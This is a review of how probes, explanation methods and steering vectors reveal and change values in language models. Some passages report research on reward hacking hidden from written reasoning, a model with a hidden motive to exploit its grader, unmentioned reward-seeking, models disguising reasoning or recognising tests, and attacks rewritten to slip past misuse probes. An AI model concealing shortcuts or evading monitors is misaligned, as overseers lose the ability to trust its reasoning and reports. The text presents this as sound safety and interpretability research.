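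Other preference training has similar effects inside the model. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) switched off parts of models one at a time to measure whether each part helped or hindered a preferred answer on tasks involving factual questions, film reviews and summaries. DPO substantially rearranged these effects and could weaken the parts that hindered the preferred answer, but some hindrance could remain.

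### How much this counts against prompting

Prompted and intrinsic values overlap substantially, and training a model to be neutral can leave the partisan information in place. These studies therefore give little support to the idea that training changes a model deeply while prompting has only a superficial effect. *Personality Vector* (2025) found even closer agreement for personality traits. On the same questionnaire, the activations of a prompted copy and a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer. That figure probably overstates the similarity, because it is based on whole activations, which also represent the question and the rest of the text.

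The compliance push is the strongest finding against prompting. If the model favours security in its career advice partly because it is obeying the prompt, it may also obey a user who tells it to stop being cautious. This would fit how easily models change sides on request, but it is an inference, because Han and colleagues did not test whether prompted values give way sooner than intrinsic ones when a user argues back.

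Their vectors are also approximations, and subtracting the overlap removes only what lies along a single estimated direction. If security occupies several directions, the "unique" remainder may still contain parts that both kinds of value use. Tam's results suggest that partisanship does occupy several directions. A difference in means separated the parties with a score of 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the trained probe reached 0.945. Removing the probe's direction still left some answers with a political lean. The best direction for detecting a value is also not necessarily the best one for changing it. Han and colleagues' probes detected values very accurately, but adding the probes' directions changed questionnaire scores less than adding differences in means.

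Vectors of this kind also predict only part of what happens when a model is trained toward a value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four base models toward 49 values, one value at a time, and measured how each change affected the other values. They checked whether values with similar vectors rose and fell together. The correlation was 0.45, and the best possible result for a measure of this type was 0.89. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. The vectors evidently capture some of how values are connected in a model, but an intrinsic vector for security does not reliably predict what a model trained to value security will be like.

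The two most directly relevant studies, by Han and colleagues and by Tam, are also limited by model size. Their models have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and Tam examined only one. Larger models with more training in following system prompts might separate obedience from values more clearly or less clearly.

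## What can probes reveal about the values behind an answer?

Researchers apply a probe to a model's activations instead of its text, so they can look for a value that the text doesn't show, even at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. If the model tells the person with the job offer to stay, a probe for security gives evidence about the answer that a judge reading only the text lacks.

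### How to build a probe

Someone building a probe for the value of security collects texts and labels each one by whether it expresses that value. They run the texts through the model and save the activation at one layer, often at the last token, because attention lets that token draw on the whole text. The choice of layer matters. When Tam trained a partisanship probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes at the first few layers barely separated Republican from Democratic tweets, and performance levelled off only from layer 14 of 32.

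The usual classifier is logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant called the bias:

- score = **weights** · **activation** + bias
- probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a probe has weights (3, 4) and a bias of −1, and the activation is (0.2, −0.1). The score is 3 × 0.2 + 4 × (−0.1) − 1 = −0.8, which gives a probability of 0.31 that the text expresses security.

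Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels. If this text is labeled as expressing security, a probability of 0.31 is too low. One training step with a step size of 1 changes the weights to about (3.14, 3.93) and the bias to −0.31, which raises the probability to 0.48. Training repeats this over all the texts until the errors stop shrinking.

The probe is then tested on texts kept out of training. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is more common than the other. In *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, probes were 68.3% to 96.7% accurate, but always guessing the more common label would have been 51.7% to 90.0% accurate. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a text with the property scores higher than a text without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

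Finally, someone has to choose the score above which a probe raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes for mistakes in models' calls to outside software. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the mistakes, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls in models with 70 billion weights, and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion. If 10 of 1,000 calls were wrong, a probe on a 70-billion-weight model would catch 9 of them and raise about 337 false alarms.

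### Examples that teach the wrong thing

A probe detects whatever separates the two sets of texts it is trained on, which may not be the value. Jin and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write texts that did and did not express security. The positive examples often used words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", while the negative ones used "social" and "policies". Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were not in the other set's top 25. A probe trained on these texts could do well by detecting talk about computers and money. It might then give a high security reading to advice to join the start-up just because it discusses savings.

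They addressed this with matched pairs. GPT-4o wrote varied positive examples, then rewrote each one so that the person acted on the opposite value, keeping the setting and sentence structure as similar as possible. In one text of a made-up pair, a woman puts her savings in a fixed account because she wants to be sure she can pay the rent. In the other, she puts them in a friend's new business because she enjoys not knowing what comes next. Both texts are about money, so they can no longer be told apart by that topic. With matched pairs, only 8 of the 25 most frequent words were unique to each side, including "safe" and "secure" for the positive texts. Jin and colleagues found that 100 pairs per value were enough.

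Some bias may remain. The researchers checked which output tokens each probe's direction favoured in Llama 3 8B. The tokens for hedonism included "indulge" and "treats", but those for security included "installing" alongside "diligence" and "awareness", perhaps because "security" can also mean computer security. The negative examples also express an opposite value, with words such as "freely" and "unpredictability". A probe trained this way measures security against freedom and risk, so its score is hard to interpret when an answer concerns none of these.

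### How accurate are they?

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) combined three collections of texts labeled for values and trained probes for all ten Schwartz values in three models. The probes' AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84, meaning they scored a text that expresses a value above one that doesn't about five times in six. That is respectable given how often people disagree about values, but too low to establish which values a single answer expresses.

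Other probes predict which of two conflicting values an answer will favor. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) used requests such as how to remove a wasp nest without professional help, where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. The system prompt stated which value had priority, and a second model judged which one the answer preserved. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would violate the priority, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88 across three models. A classifier based only on word counts scored 0.68 to 0.70, though a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap. With the full answer available, the word-count classifier scored 0.83 to 0.86 and the probes 0.87 to 0.92, so the probes' main advantage was in predicting violations before the answer was written.

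For political slant, Tam's probe reached an AUROC of 0.945, whereas Llama 3.1 8B named the party behind a tweet correctly only 64.4% of the time when asked. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. But AUROC and accuracy are on different scales. If the probe's scores for each party followed bell curves of equal width, the reported distance between them would correspond to about 83% accuracy. That is still well above 64.4%, but the probe was trained on labelled tweets, while the model was only asked a question.

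In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate method, the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM). An RFM fits a non-linear predictor to labelled activations, finds the directions that most affect its predictions, gives them more weight and fits again. The most influential direction becomes the concept vector. For monitoring, a second predictor combines the readings from all layers. *Science* published the work in February 2026, but the table gives the preprint's F1 scores. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. The first three rows concern Llama 3.3 70B.

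| Method | Harmful tasks for agents | Toxic chat | Untruthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.907 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

Reading activations worked clearly better than asking a model on the first two tasks and made little difference on the third. The RFM added less, since ordinary logistic regression came close or did slightly better. Comparing probes with asking a model also favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples. GPT-4o's score of 0.127 is so low that its instructions or its cut-off for "harmful" may partly explain it. According to UC San Diego, the researchers could not test the method on closed commercial models such as Claude.

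### New topics, styles and languages

Probes often score high because the test data resembles the training data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for harmful intent on 29 datasets, leaving one out of training at a time. AUROC was 0.998 on familiar data, but the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets. At a fixed threshold, accuracy depended far more on which dataset was left out than on the probe's design. The probes had evidently learned a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets, much like the first security probe of Jin and colleagues.

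Deception probes have the same weakness. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with AUROC above 0.96 on clean tests fail when the style of the text changes. Training on varied styles restored AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles not used in training, so the activations still contained the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about probes that detect incorrect answers. A new probe trained on the new data often worked well, so the old one failed because the relation between activations and correctness had changed. The problem was worse for long answers, which is a concern for probes applied to advice.

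Broader training may not produce one probe that works in every case. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. Picking the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032. Picking the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108, though that choice relied on hindsight. The same could well be true of values, since security in a question about a job may look different from security in a question about a country's borders.

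Che and Wu tried to predict conflicts for which the probe had no labels. They gave each value a position on a shared axis. If honesty is 0.5 above helpfulness and privacy is 0.2 above it, the weight for honesty against privacy is 0.3. These composed probes had an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81 across five models when read from full answers. They did best when one side of the conflict was helpfulness or autonomy and worse when both values were protective, such as honesty and privacy. The method had only ten kinds of conflict to learn from, and it put honesty and privacy in the wrong order.

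Some probes still work when the text changes. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe detected when a model mixed up which items in a text go together. It remained better at this than the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of distraction changed. There is less evidence about changes of language. Beaglehole and colleagues report that their concept vectors transfer well between human languages, but Liscio and colleagues wrote all their scenarios in English.

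### Probes on deployed models

Google and Anthropic have both published descriptions of probes built for models in public use. These probes are designed to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, not Schwartz values.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Because a probe reuses activations the model already computes, it needs over 10,000 times less compute than having a second language model read each request. The table compares a basic probe, the probe the researchers selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge.

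| Error | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms, very long ordinary requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks, very long requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
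| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten to avoid detection | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The basic probe fails on long requests because it averages its scores over all tokens. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 99,990 score −1, the average is still about −1. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which is 5 in this example. Training on long requests also works, but it made training 22 times more expensive.

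Setting the threshold means deciding which errors matter more. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are rare and most users have done nothing wrong. They also tried sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the margins of error were wide. The findings informed probes that now run in Gemini for ordinary users.

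Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The final score combines the two, because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The false-alarm rate must be lower still, because some of the flagged exchanges would be real attacks. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model checked everything.

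These deployments show that probes use little enough compute to run on all traffic, but values are harder to probe for. A request for help with an attack is rare and fairly distinct, while most career advice gives some weight to security.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

The main objection to probes is that they show only that information is present in the activations. For example, the person with the job offer may have mentioned a mortgage. A probe might then detect security in the activations even if the model recommends the start-up for unrelated reasons.

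Some of the information a probe finds may come from the probe itself rather than the model, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples. Researchers test for this with control tasks, in which they give each word a random label, so that only memorizing can succeed, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the control probe does nearly as well as the real one, the real probe's score is weak evidence about the model. A good result on this test rules out memorizing, but doesn't show that the information affects the model's answer.

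Ablation addresses that question more directly by removing the probe's direction from the activation and checking whether the model's answer changes. In the two-number example, the weights (3, 4) have a length of 5, so the direction of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.2, −0.1) has a reading of 0.04 along it. Subtracting 0.04 times the direction leaves (0.176, −0.132), which the probe scores at −1, the bias. Removing the direction from every text's activation gives them all this score, so the probe can no longer tell them apart. If the model's answers also change, the direction probably affected them.

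If removing a direction doesn't change the model's answers, the result is ambiguous. After Tam removed the partisan direction at layer 18, Llama's description of Bernie Sanders became bland and factual, but it still completed "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy "a step back for patient care". The model may not have relied on the direction for that completion, or later layers may have rebuilt the slant from information stored elsewhere.

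Researchers can also push activations along a direction and compare the effect with that of a push in a random direction. Che and Wu had a judge rate answers from −100 to 100 according to which of two values they favoured. Reversing the push changed the ratings of Qwen2.5-7B's answers by 42.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for random directions. This is good evidence that such directions can influence how the model resolves a conflict. But Che and Wu estimated these directions differently from the ones they used for prediction, so the experiment supports the probes only indirectly. A strong push can also create an effect that the direction doesn't have in ordinary use.

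Steering with a probe can also fail. Probes in *Detection Without Correction* (2026) could detect hallucinations, where a model makes things up, but steering with them did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. Beaglehole and colleagues explain why a direction that detects a concept may not control it. A direction that distinguishes English from Chinese could rely entirely on the difference in script, and there is no obvious reason why adding it to the model's activations should make the model translate. In their experiments, such directions often did steer the model, which they consider surprising and unexplained. Researchers therefore need to test whether steering with each value probe changes the model's answers.

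### What a probe can add to steering

A developer can use a probe to check whether a value prompt has had a lasting effect. Liscio and colleagues did this in ten-turn conversations where the system prompt told the model to favour self-direction and a second model, playing a user, pushed toward security. They subtracted the security score from the self-direction score, with each in standard deviations. For Qwen3-14B, the difference was 2.10 after the first reply and between 0.1 and 0.4 after each later reply. For Llama 3.1 70B it fell from 1.13 to 0.40, and for the 8B version it held steady.

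The prompt's fading doesn't explain all of Qwen's drop, because the same measure fell by 0.87 over a conversation in which nobody asked for either value. Liscio and colleagues also trained their probes on separate short texts and didn't check the probes' readings of conversations against human judgments. Still, the replies stayed fluent throughout, so someone checking only their quality would have had no reason to suspect a change.

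Such a check can't distinguish a prompted value from an intrinsic one. Adding a second probe that detects the push to comply found by Han and colleagues might help, but that would need testing.

Researchers can also use a probe to decide when to steer. *Legible Failures* changed the activations only when the probe's reading differed from the model's answer, and accuracy rose in all eight models tested. Jin and colleagues adjust an activation only if the probe's probability for the target value is below a threshold. Any probe error then becomes a steering error, since a false alarm leads to steering an answer that needed no correction.

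The same probe shouldn't be used on the altered activations to confirm that the push worked. Adding 0.5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the example's score by 2.5, whatever the text, so the probability goes from 0.31 to 0.85 before the model has written anything different. Liscio and colleagues avoid this problem by running the finished conversation through the model again without the push and reading the probe then.

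For an audit, averages matter more than single readings. A company could ask its model the same few thousand questions before and after a change to the system prompt, such as xAI's in July 2025, and compare the average reading for each value. Even a probe that is often wrong about individual answers could reveal a large shift. But a new writing style might change the readings too, so the company would still need people or a second model to read a sample of the answers.

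## What can explanations of a model's answers contribute?

A probe can detect a value such as security in a model's activations when it gives advice, but it doesn't show what caused that value to appear. Explanation methods look for the cause, which could be a word in the question, a line in the system prompt, the model's inferences about the user or a flaw in its training data. Someone who wants different advice has to know which of these to change.

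### Finding the words that matter

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. If a bank's model rejects a loan, the explanation might be that it would have approved a loan $16,000 smaller. This works because the model takes a list of separate facts as input and produces a single yes-or-no decision, which is always the same for the same input.

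*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) explains that language models meet none of these conditions. Their output can be several paragraphs of advice rather than a single decision that can flip. The order and grammar of a prompt matter, so the effect of removing a word depends on what replaces it. Because the answers are random, the outcome can change even when the prompt stays the same.

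The researchers therefore put a classifier after the language model and run the two together many times. The classifier labels each answer, and the labels are combined into one score, such as the share of answers that lean right. An explanation is a set of words that brings the score below a chosen threshold when the algorithm hides them all, but not if any of them is left visible. The algorithm replaces each hidden word with underscores, so the input still shows that something was there.

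Suppose the person with the job offer writes, "I have a mortgage and a secure job. Should I take a risky one I would love?" Eight of ten answers put security first, and the threshold is 50%. The algorithm masks each word in turn and generates ten new answers each time. These are some of the made-up results:

| Words masked | Answers that put security first |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| "mortgage" | 30% |
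| "secure" | 60% |
| "risky" | 60% |
| "love" | 90% |
| "secure" and "risky" | 40% |

"Mortgage" is an explanation by itself. The algorithm then tries combinations of the other words, smallest first, and finds that "secure" and "risky" form an explanation together, although neither is enough alone. It skips larger sets that contain this pair, since the extra words would add nothing. In the study, the search ended after five explanations or 60 seconds.

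One real prompt was the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Llama 3.1 8B continued it with a right-leaning news story in 8 of 10 tries, and in 3 of 10 when "RFK" was masked with underscores. A smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, also wrote a right-leaning story in 8 of 10 tries when nothing was masked. Masking "Trump" reduced that to 0, but masking "to" reduced it to 1. The word "to" has no obvious political slant, so the underscores may have had an effect by making the line look less like a headline.

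With only ten tries per test, a result can also be due to chance. If a headline's true rate of right-leaning stories were 60% and masking had no effect, ten stories would still include four or fewer right-leaning ones 17% of the time. A ten-word headline would then produce one or two false explanations on average. More tries would help, but testing each word of a 100-word prompt already takes 1,000 answers, and testing every pair takes another 49,500.

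### Do the explanations help anyone change the output?

The best evidence comes from the study of political leaning. Goethals and colleagues picked the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the prompts. Among headlines they had not yet analysed, the 100 with the most of these words led OLMo to write right-leaning stories 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the rate fell to 31.4%. They did not replace other words for comparison, so some of the drop could come from the rewording itself.

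The study of stories did include a comparison with random sentences. The algorithm masked whole sentences because the prompts were long, and the score was the average negativity of the stories. Paraphrasing the sentences it identified lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations.

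The third study examined whether explanations help testers find new prompts that elicit toxic text. Such text is so rare that the researchers ran each prompt 100 times and set the threshold at 5%. Prompts built around five words from explanations produced toxic text 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built around five random words from the prompts that elicited it most often. Results varied so much between prompts that this difference could easily be due to chance.

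None of the three studies used Schwartz's values. For personal advice, the method also tends to find words that should affect the answer. A user's mortgage, for example, is a good reason for caution, and a developer shouldn't delete it from the question. It would be better to mask the system prompt one sentence at a time, which would be a systematic version of xAI's search for the faulty lines in Grok's instructions.

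### Scoring every word

Input attribution scores each word's contribution. A common version, the Shapley value, averages the effect of adding a word over all the orders in which words could be added. Suppose that masking both "mortgage" and "secure" in the example leaves 20% of answers putting security first. Adding "mortgage" first raises the share from 20% to 60%, and adding it after "secure" raises the share from 30% to 80%. The value for "mortgage" is the average of 40 and 50, or 45 points. "Secure" gets 15 points, and together they account for the whole rise from 20% to 80%.

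Calculating the values exactly for 20 words involves over a million combinations, so people usually estimate them. The results can also be hard to interpret. Goethals and colleagues cite work by Mohammadi in which seemingly unimportant tokens had a disproportionate influence on the output.

Long answers make attribution harder still. Attribution often explains the score of one output token, so a 300-token answer has 300 scores to explain. If "stay" appears early in the answer, the later tokens mostly follow from it, and their attributions may reveal little about the mortgage's effect. Scoring the answer as a whole, as in the example, avoids this problem but requires many runs. Attribution can suggest which words to edit first, but someone still has to test the edit.

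### Descriptions of activations in words

Masking shows which words affect a model's answer, but not how the model interprets them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text is positive. The software adds the activations to the residual stream at the placeholder tokens. They trained the oracle on about a million examples of answering questions about system prompts, doing simple classification, and guessing the words before or after an activation.

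To measure accuracy, the researchers tested the oracle on activations from models whose secrets they already knew. Some models were trained to hint at a word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. For models that followed hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. A harder test used models trained on facts about fictional people, such as a favourite food. Given activations from little more than the person's name, the oracle identified the right fact about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

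The oracle's answers are often wrong, and it answers even when it has little evidence because it was not trained to express uncertainty. Other answers are too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which this was true of about half of the free-text answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how further training can also make an oracle unable to detect particular concepts.

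Questions cause a problem of their own. An oracle asked whether the model is putting security first may say yes because that sounds plausible. A natural-language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for a close match, which they measure as

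fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the error averages 3 and the distance averages 10, the result is 0.7. The autoencoders in the study, which Anthropic trained on its Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A close match doesn't prove that a description is true, since the two copies could develop a private code. The researchers found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the match. They also checked the descriptions against facts known from the text, such as a user's occupation. Accuracy improved with training, though on one test only from 83% to 86%.

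The descriptions also often made false claims about the text, and training didn't make these less frequent. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. If descriptions of the job question repeatedly mentioned a user worried about money, that would deserve more trust than a quotation about rent that appeared only once.

In a more practical test, an automated auditor investigated a Claude model that had been given a hidden motive to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in only 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it. The autoencoder is also slow, since it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation.

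### The model's own account

The easiest explanation to get is the one the model writes itself. A model asked why it gave certain advice will produce a fluent reason, but it composes that reason after the answer, and its training favours text that looks helpful. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this text can be part of the computation, and that training puts less pressure on the model to make it look good as long as only the final answer is rewarded. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, reading the reasoning exposed cheating on coding tasks far better than watching only actions and outputs.

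An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the answer. Researchers can test this by introducing a known cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to recur in the public version of the model.

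Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. A shortcut means exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task properly. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

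In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalised model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was worth reading, but the absence of a mention had become weaker evidence that it hadn't taken one. The same could happen with values. If a developer penalised a model for writing "this user sounds timid, so recommend staying", the model might stop writing that sentence but still give the same advice.

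Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason, according to passages the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It is less clear how easily models can disguise their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treats their difficulty in doing so as reassuring, but Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

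### From an explanation to a change

An explanation of a model's answers can help a developer decide where to intervene, but it doesn't change the answers. For example, a developer might learn that a line in the system prompt makes the model's career advice cautious. To make the advice less cautious, the developer still has to change that line and measure the answers again.

A developer might ask the model 200 career questions and find that 80% of the answers put security first. Masking the system prompt one sentence at a time might then show that the share falls to 45% without "Always point out what could go wrong." Deleting that sentence would also lose useful warnings, so the developer could change it to "Point out what could go wrong and what could go well" and test again. If the share is now 60%, the developer can keep the new sentence or look for a second cause.

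Sometimes the cause is in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language well before it switched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not, a cause that editing a single prompt would not have removed.

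Researchers can also steer a model by editing an explanation of its activations. In the odd-number experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, turned both versions back into activations and subtracted one from the other. Adding the resulting vector made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. A similar edit to change a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. Changing "wants safety" to "wants freedom" in a description of the job question might produce a vector for steering advice, but the researchers did not try anything like this.

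The second measurement needs new questions, because if the developer chose the first ones for their unusually cautious answers, some answers would look less cautious on a second try even without an edit. It also needs a comparison with an arbitrary edit of the same size, because random paraphrasing had a large effect on the stories. Some of the questions should come from real users, since a model that recognises an artificial dilemma as a test may not give the advice it would give someone facing a real decision. Anthropic used its autoencoder and found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

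## How does adding a value vector change what a model says?

To steer a model toward security, a researcher first needs a value vector, such as the difference in means between texts that express security and texts that express its opposite. The researcher then chooses a layer and a steering strength, and the software adds the vector at each token while the model writes its answer:

new activation = **h** + α**v**

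Here **h** is the activation, **v** is the value vector and α is the steering strength. Suppose the activations average (0.8, 0.6) for the security texts and (0.2, 0) for the others, so the difference, **v**, is (0.6, 0.6). With α = 2, an activation of (0.2, −0.1) becomes (1.4, 1.1). All later layers then work from the changed activation, and attention carries the change to the tokens that follow.

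Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding the difference in means to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. In their tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, the difference in means changed the model's answers more than three alternatives did, for all seven behaviours they tried. The proof is only about distances between activations, so the experiments are the better reason to use this vector.

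Researchers usually find the layer to steer by trying many. The best ones tend to be in the middle or somewhat earlier, but the position varies between models, so a new model needs its own search. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best layer was 26 or 29 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B and 32 of 64 for Qwen3.6-27B.

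### Where the method comes from

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) popularized the method. Its version, activation addition, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". When the researchers added the difference between the two prompts' activations, a model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

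A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also captures any unrelated differences between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The method adds the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

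One behaviour tested was corrigibility, here meaning a willingness to let people change the model. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answers an average probability of 0.57. Adding the corrigibility vector raised this average to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, hardly changed the model's multiple-choice answers but did change what it wrote in its own words.

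### Why a strong push breaks the text

A vector raises the scores of some tokens more than others. Suppose the next word in the career advice can only be "stay", "go" or "secure", and each unit of strength adds 1 to the score of "stay", 2 to "secure" and nothing to "go". If the scores start at 2, 2 and −1, softmax gives these probabilities:

| Strength | "stay" | "go" | "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|
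| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.5% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 99.3% |

At a strength of 2, the model is more likely to advise staying and can still write a normal sentence. At 8, it would write "secure" at almost every step, whether or not the word fits.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that in a simplified language model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as steering strength increases, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak first. A useful range of strengths lies between those peaks and the point where probability collapses onto a few tokens. This range depends on the preceding text, so one fixed strength cannot suit every question equally well. Experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions.

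In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose another reason why strong steering degrades a model's output. In ordinary use, activations stay within a limited region, and the later layers have learned to turn only activations from that region into text. A large push moves the activation outside it. To test this, they measured the probabilities of matched pairs of answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. The preference for the first answer grew steadily at low steering strengths, then levelled off. The combined probability of the two answers, a sign that the model could still do the task, was highest near zero strength and fell as the push grew. Scaling up the weight changes from fine-tuning produced similar curves, so the problem is not unique to steering. The curves fit the proposed explanation well but don't rule out others.

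Coherence can drop steeply as steering strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from Qwen3.5-27B were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5. That experiment steered 16 layers at once. Herbster and colleagues steered a single layer of Llama at a strength of 4 and got mostly coherent text, so strength values can't be compared between studies. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that text became incoherent sooner when researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed it, and that declines on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict when this would happen.

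One remedy is to shrink the steered activation back to its original length, so that steering changes only its direction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports a consistent benefit from this. Another is to steer less strongly, and only where necessary.

### ConVA: the smallest sufficient push

Jin and colleagues took the second approach in ConVA (Controlled Value Vector Activation), which gets its value vector from a probe instead of a difference in means. The probe from the earlier example, with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −1, has a straight boundary between activations that express security and those that don't. The weights form a vector at a right angle to this boundary, called its normal vector. Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the value vector (0.6, 0.8).

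ConVA applies the probe to each activation. If the probability of security is below a chosen threshold P₀, the software adds the vector multiplied by

ε = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − **w** · **h** − b] / |**w**|

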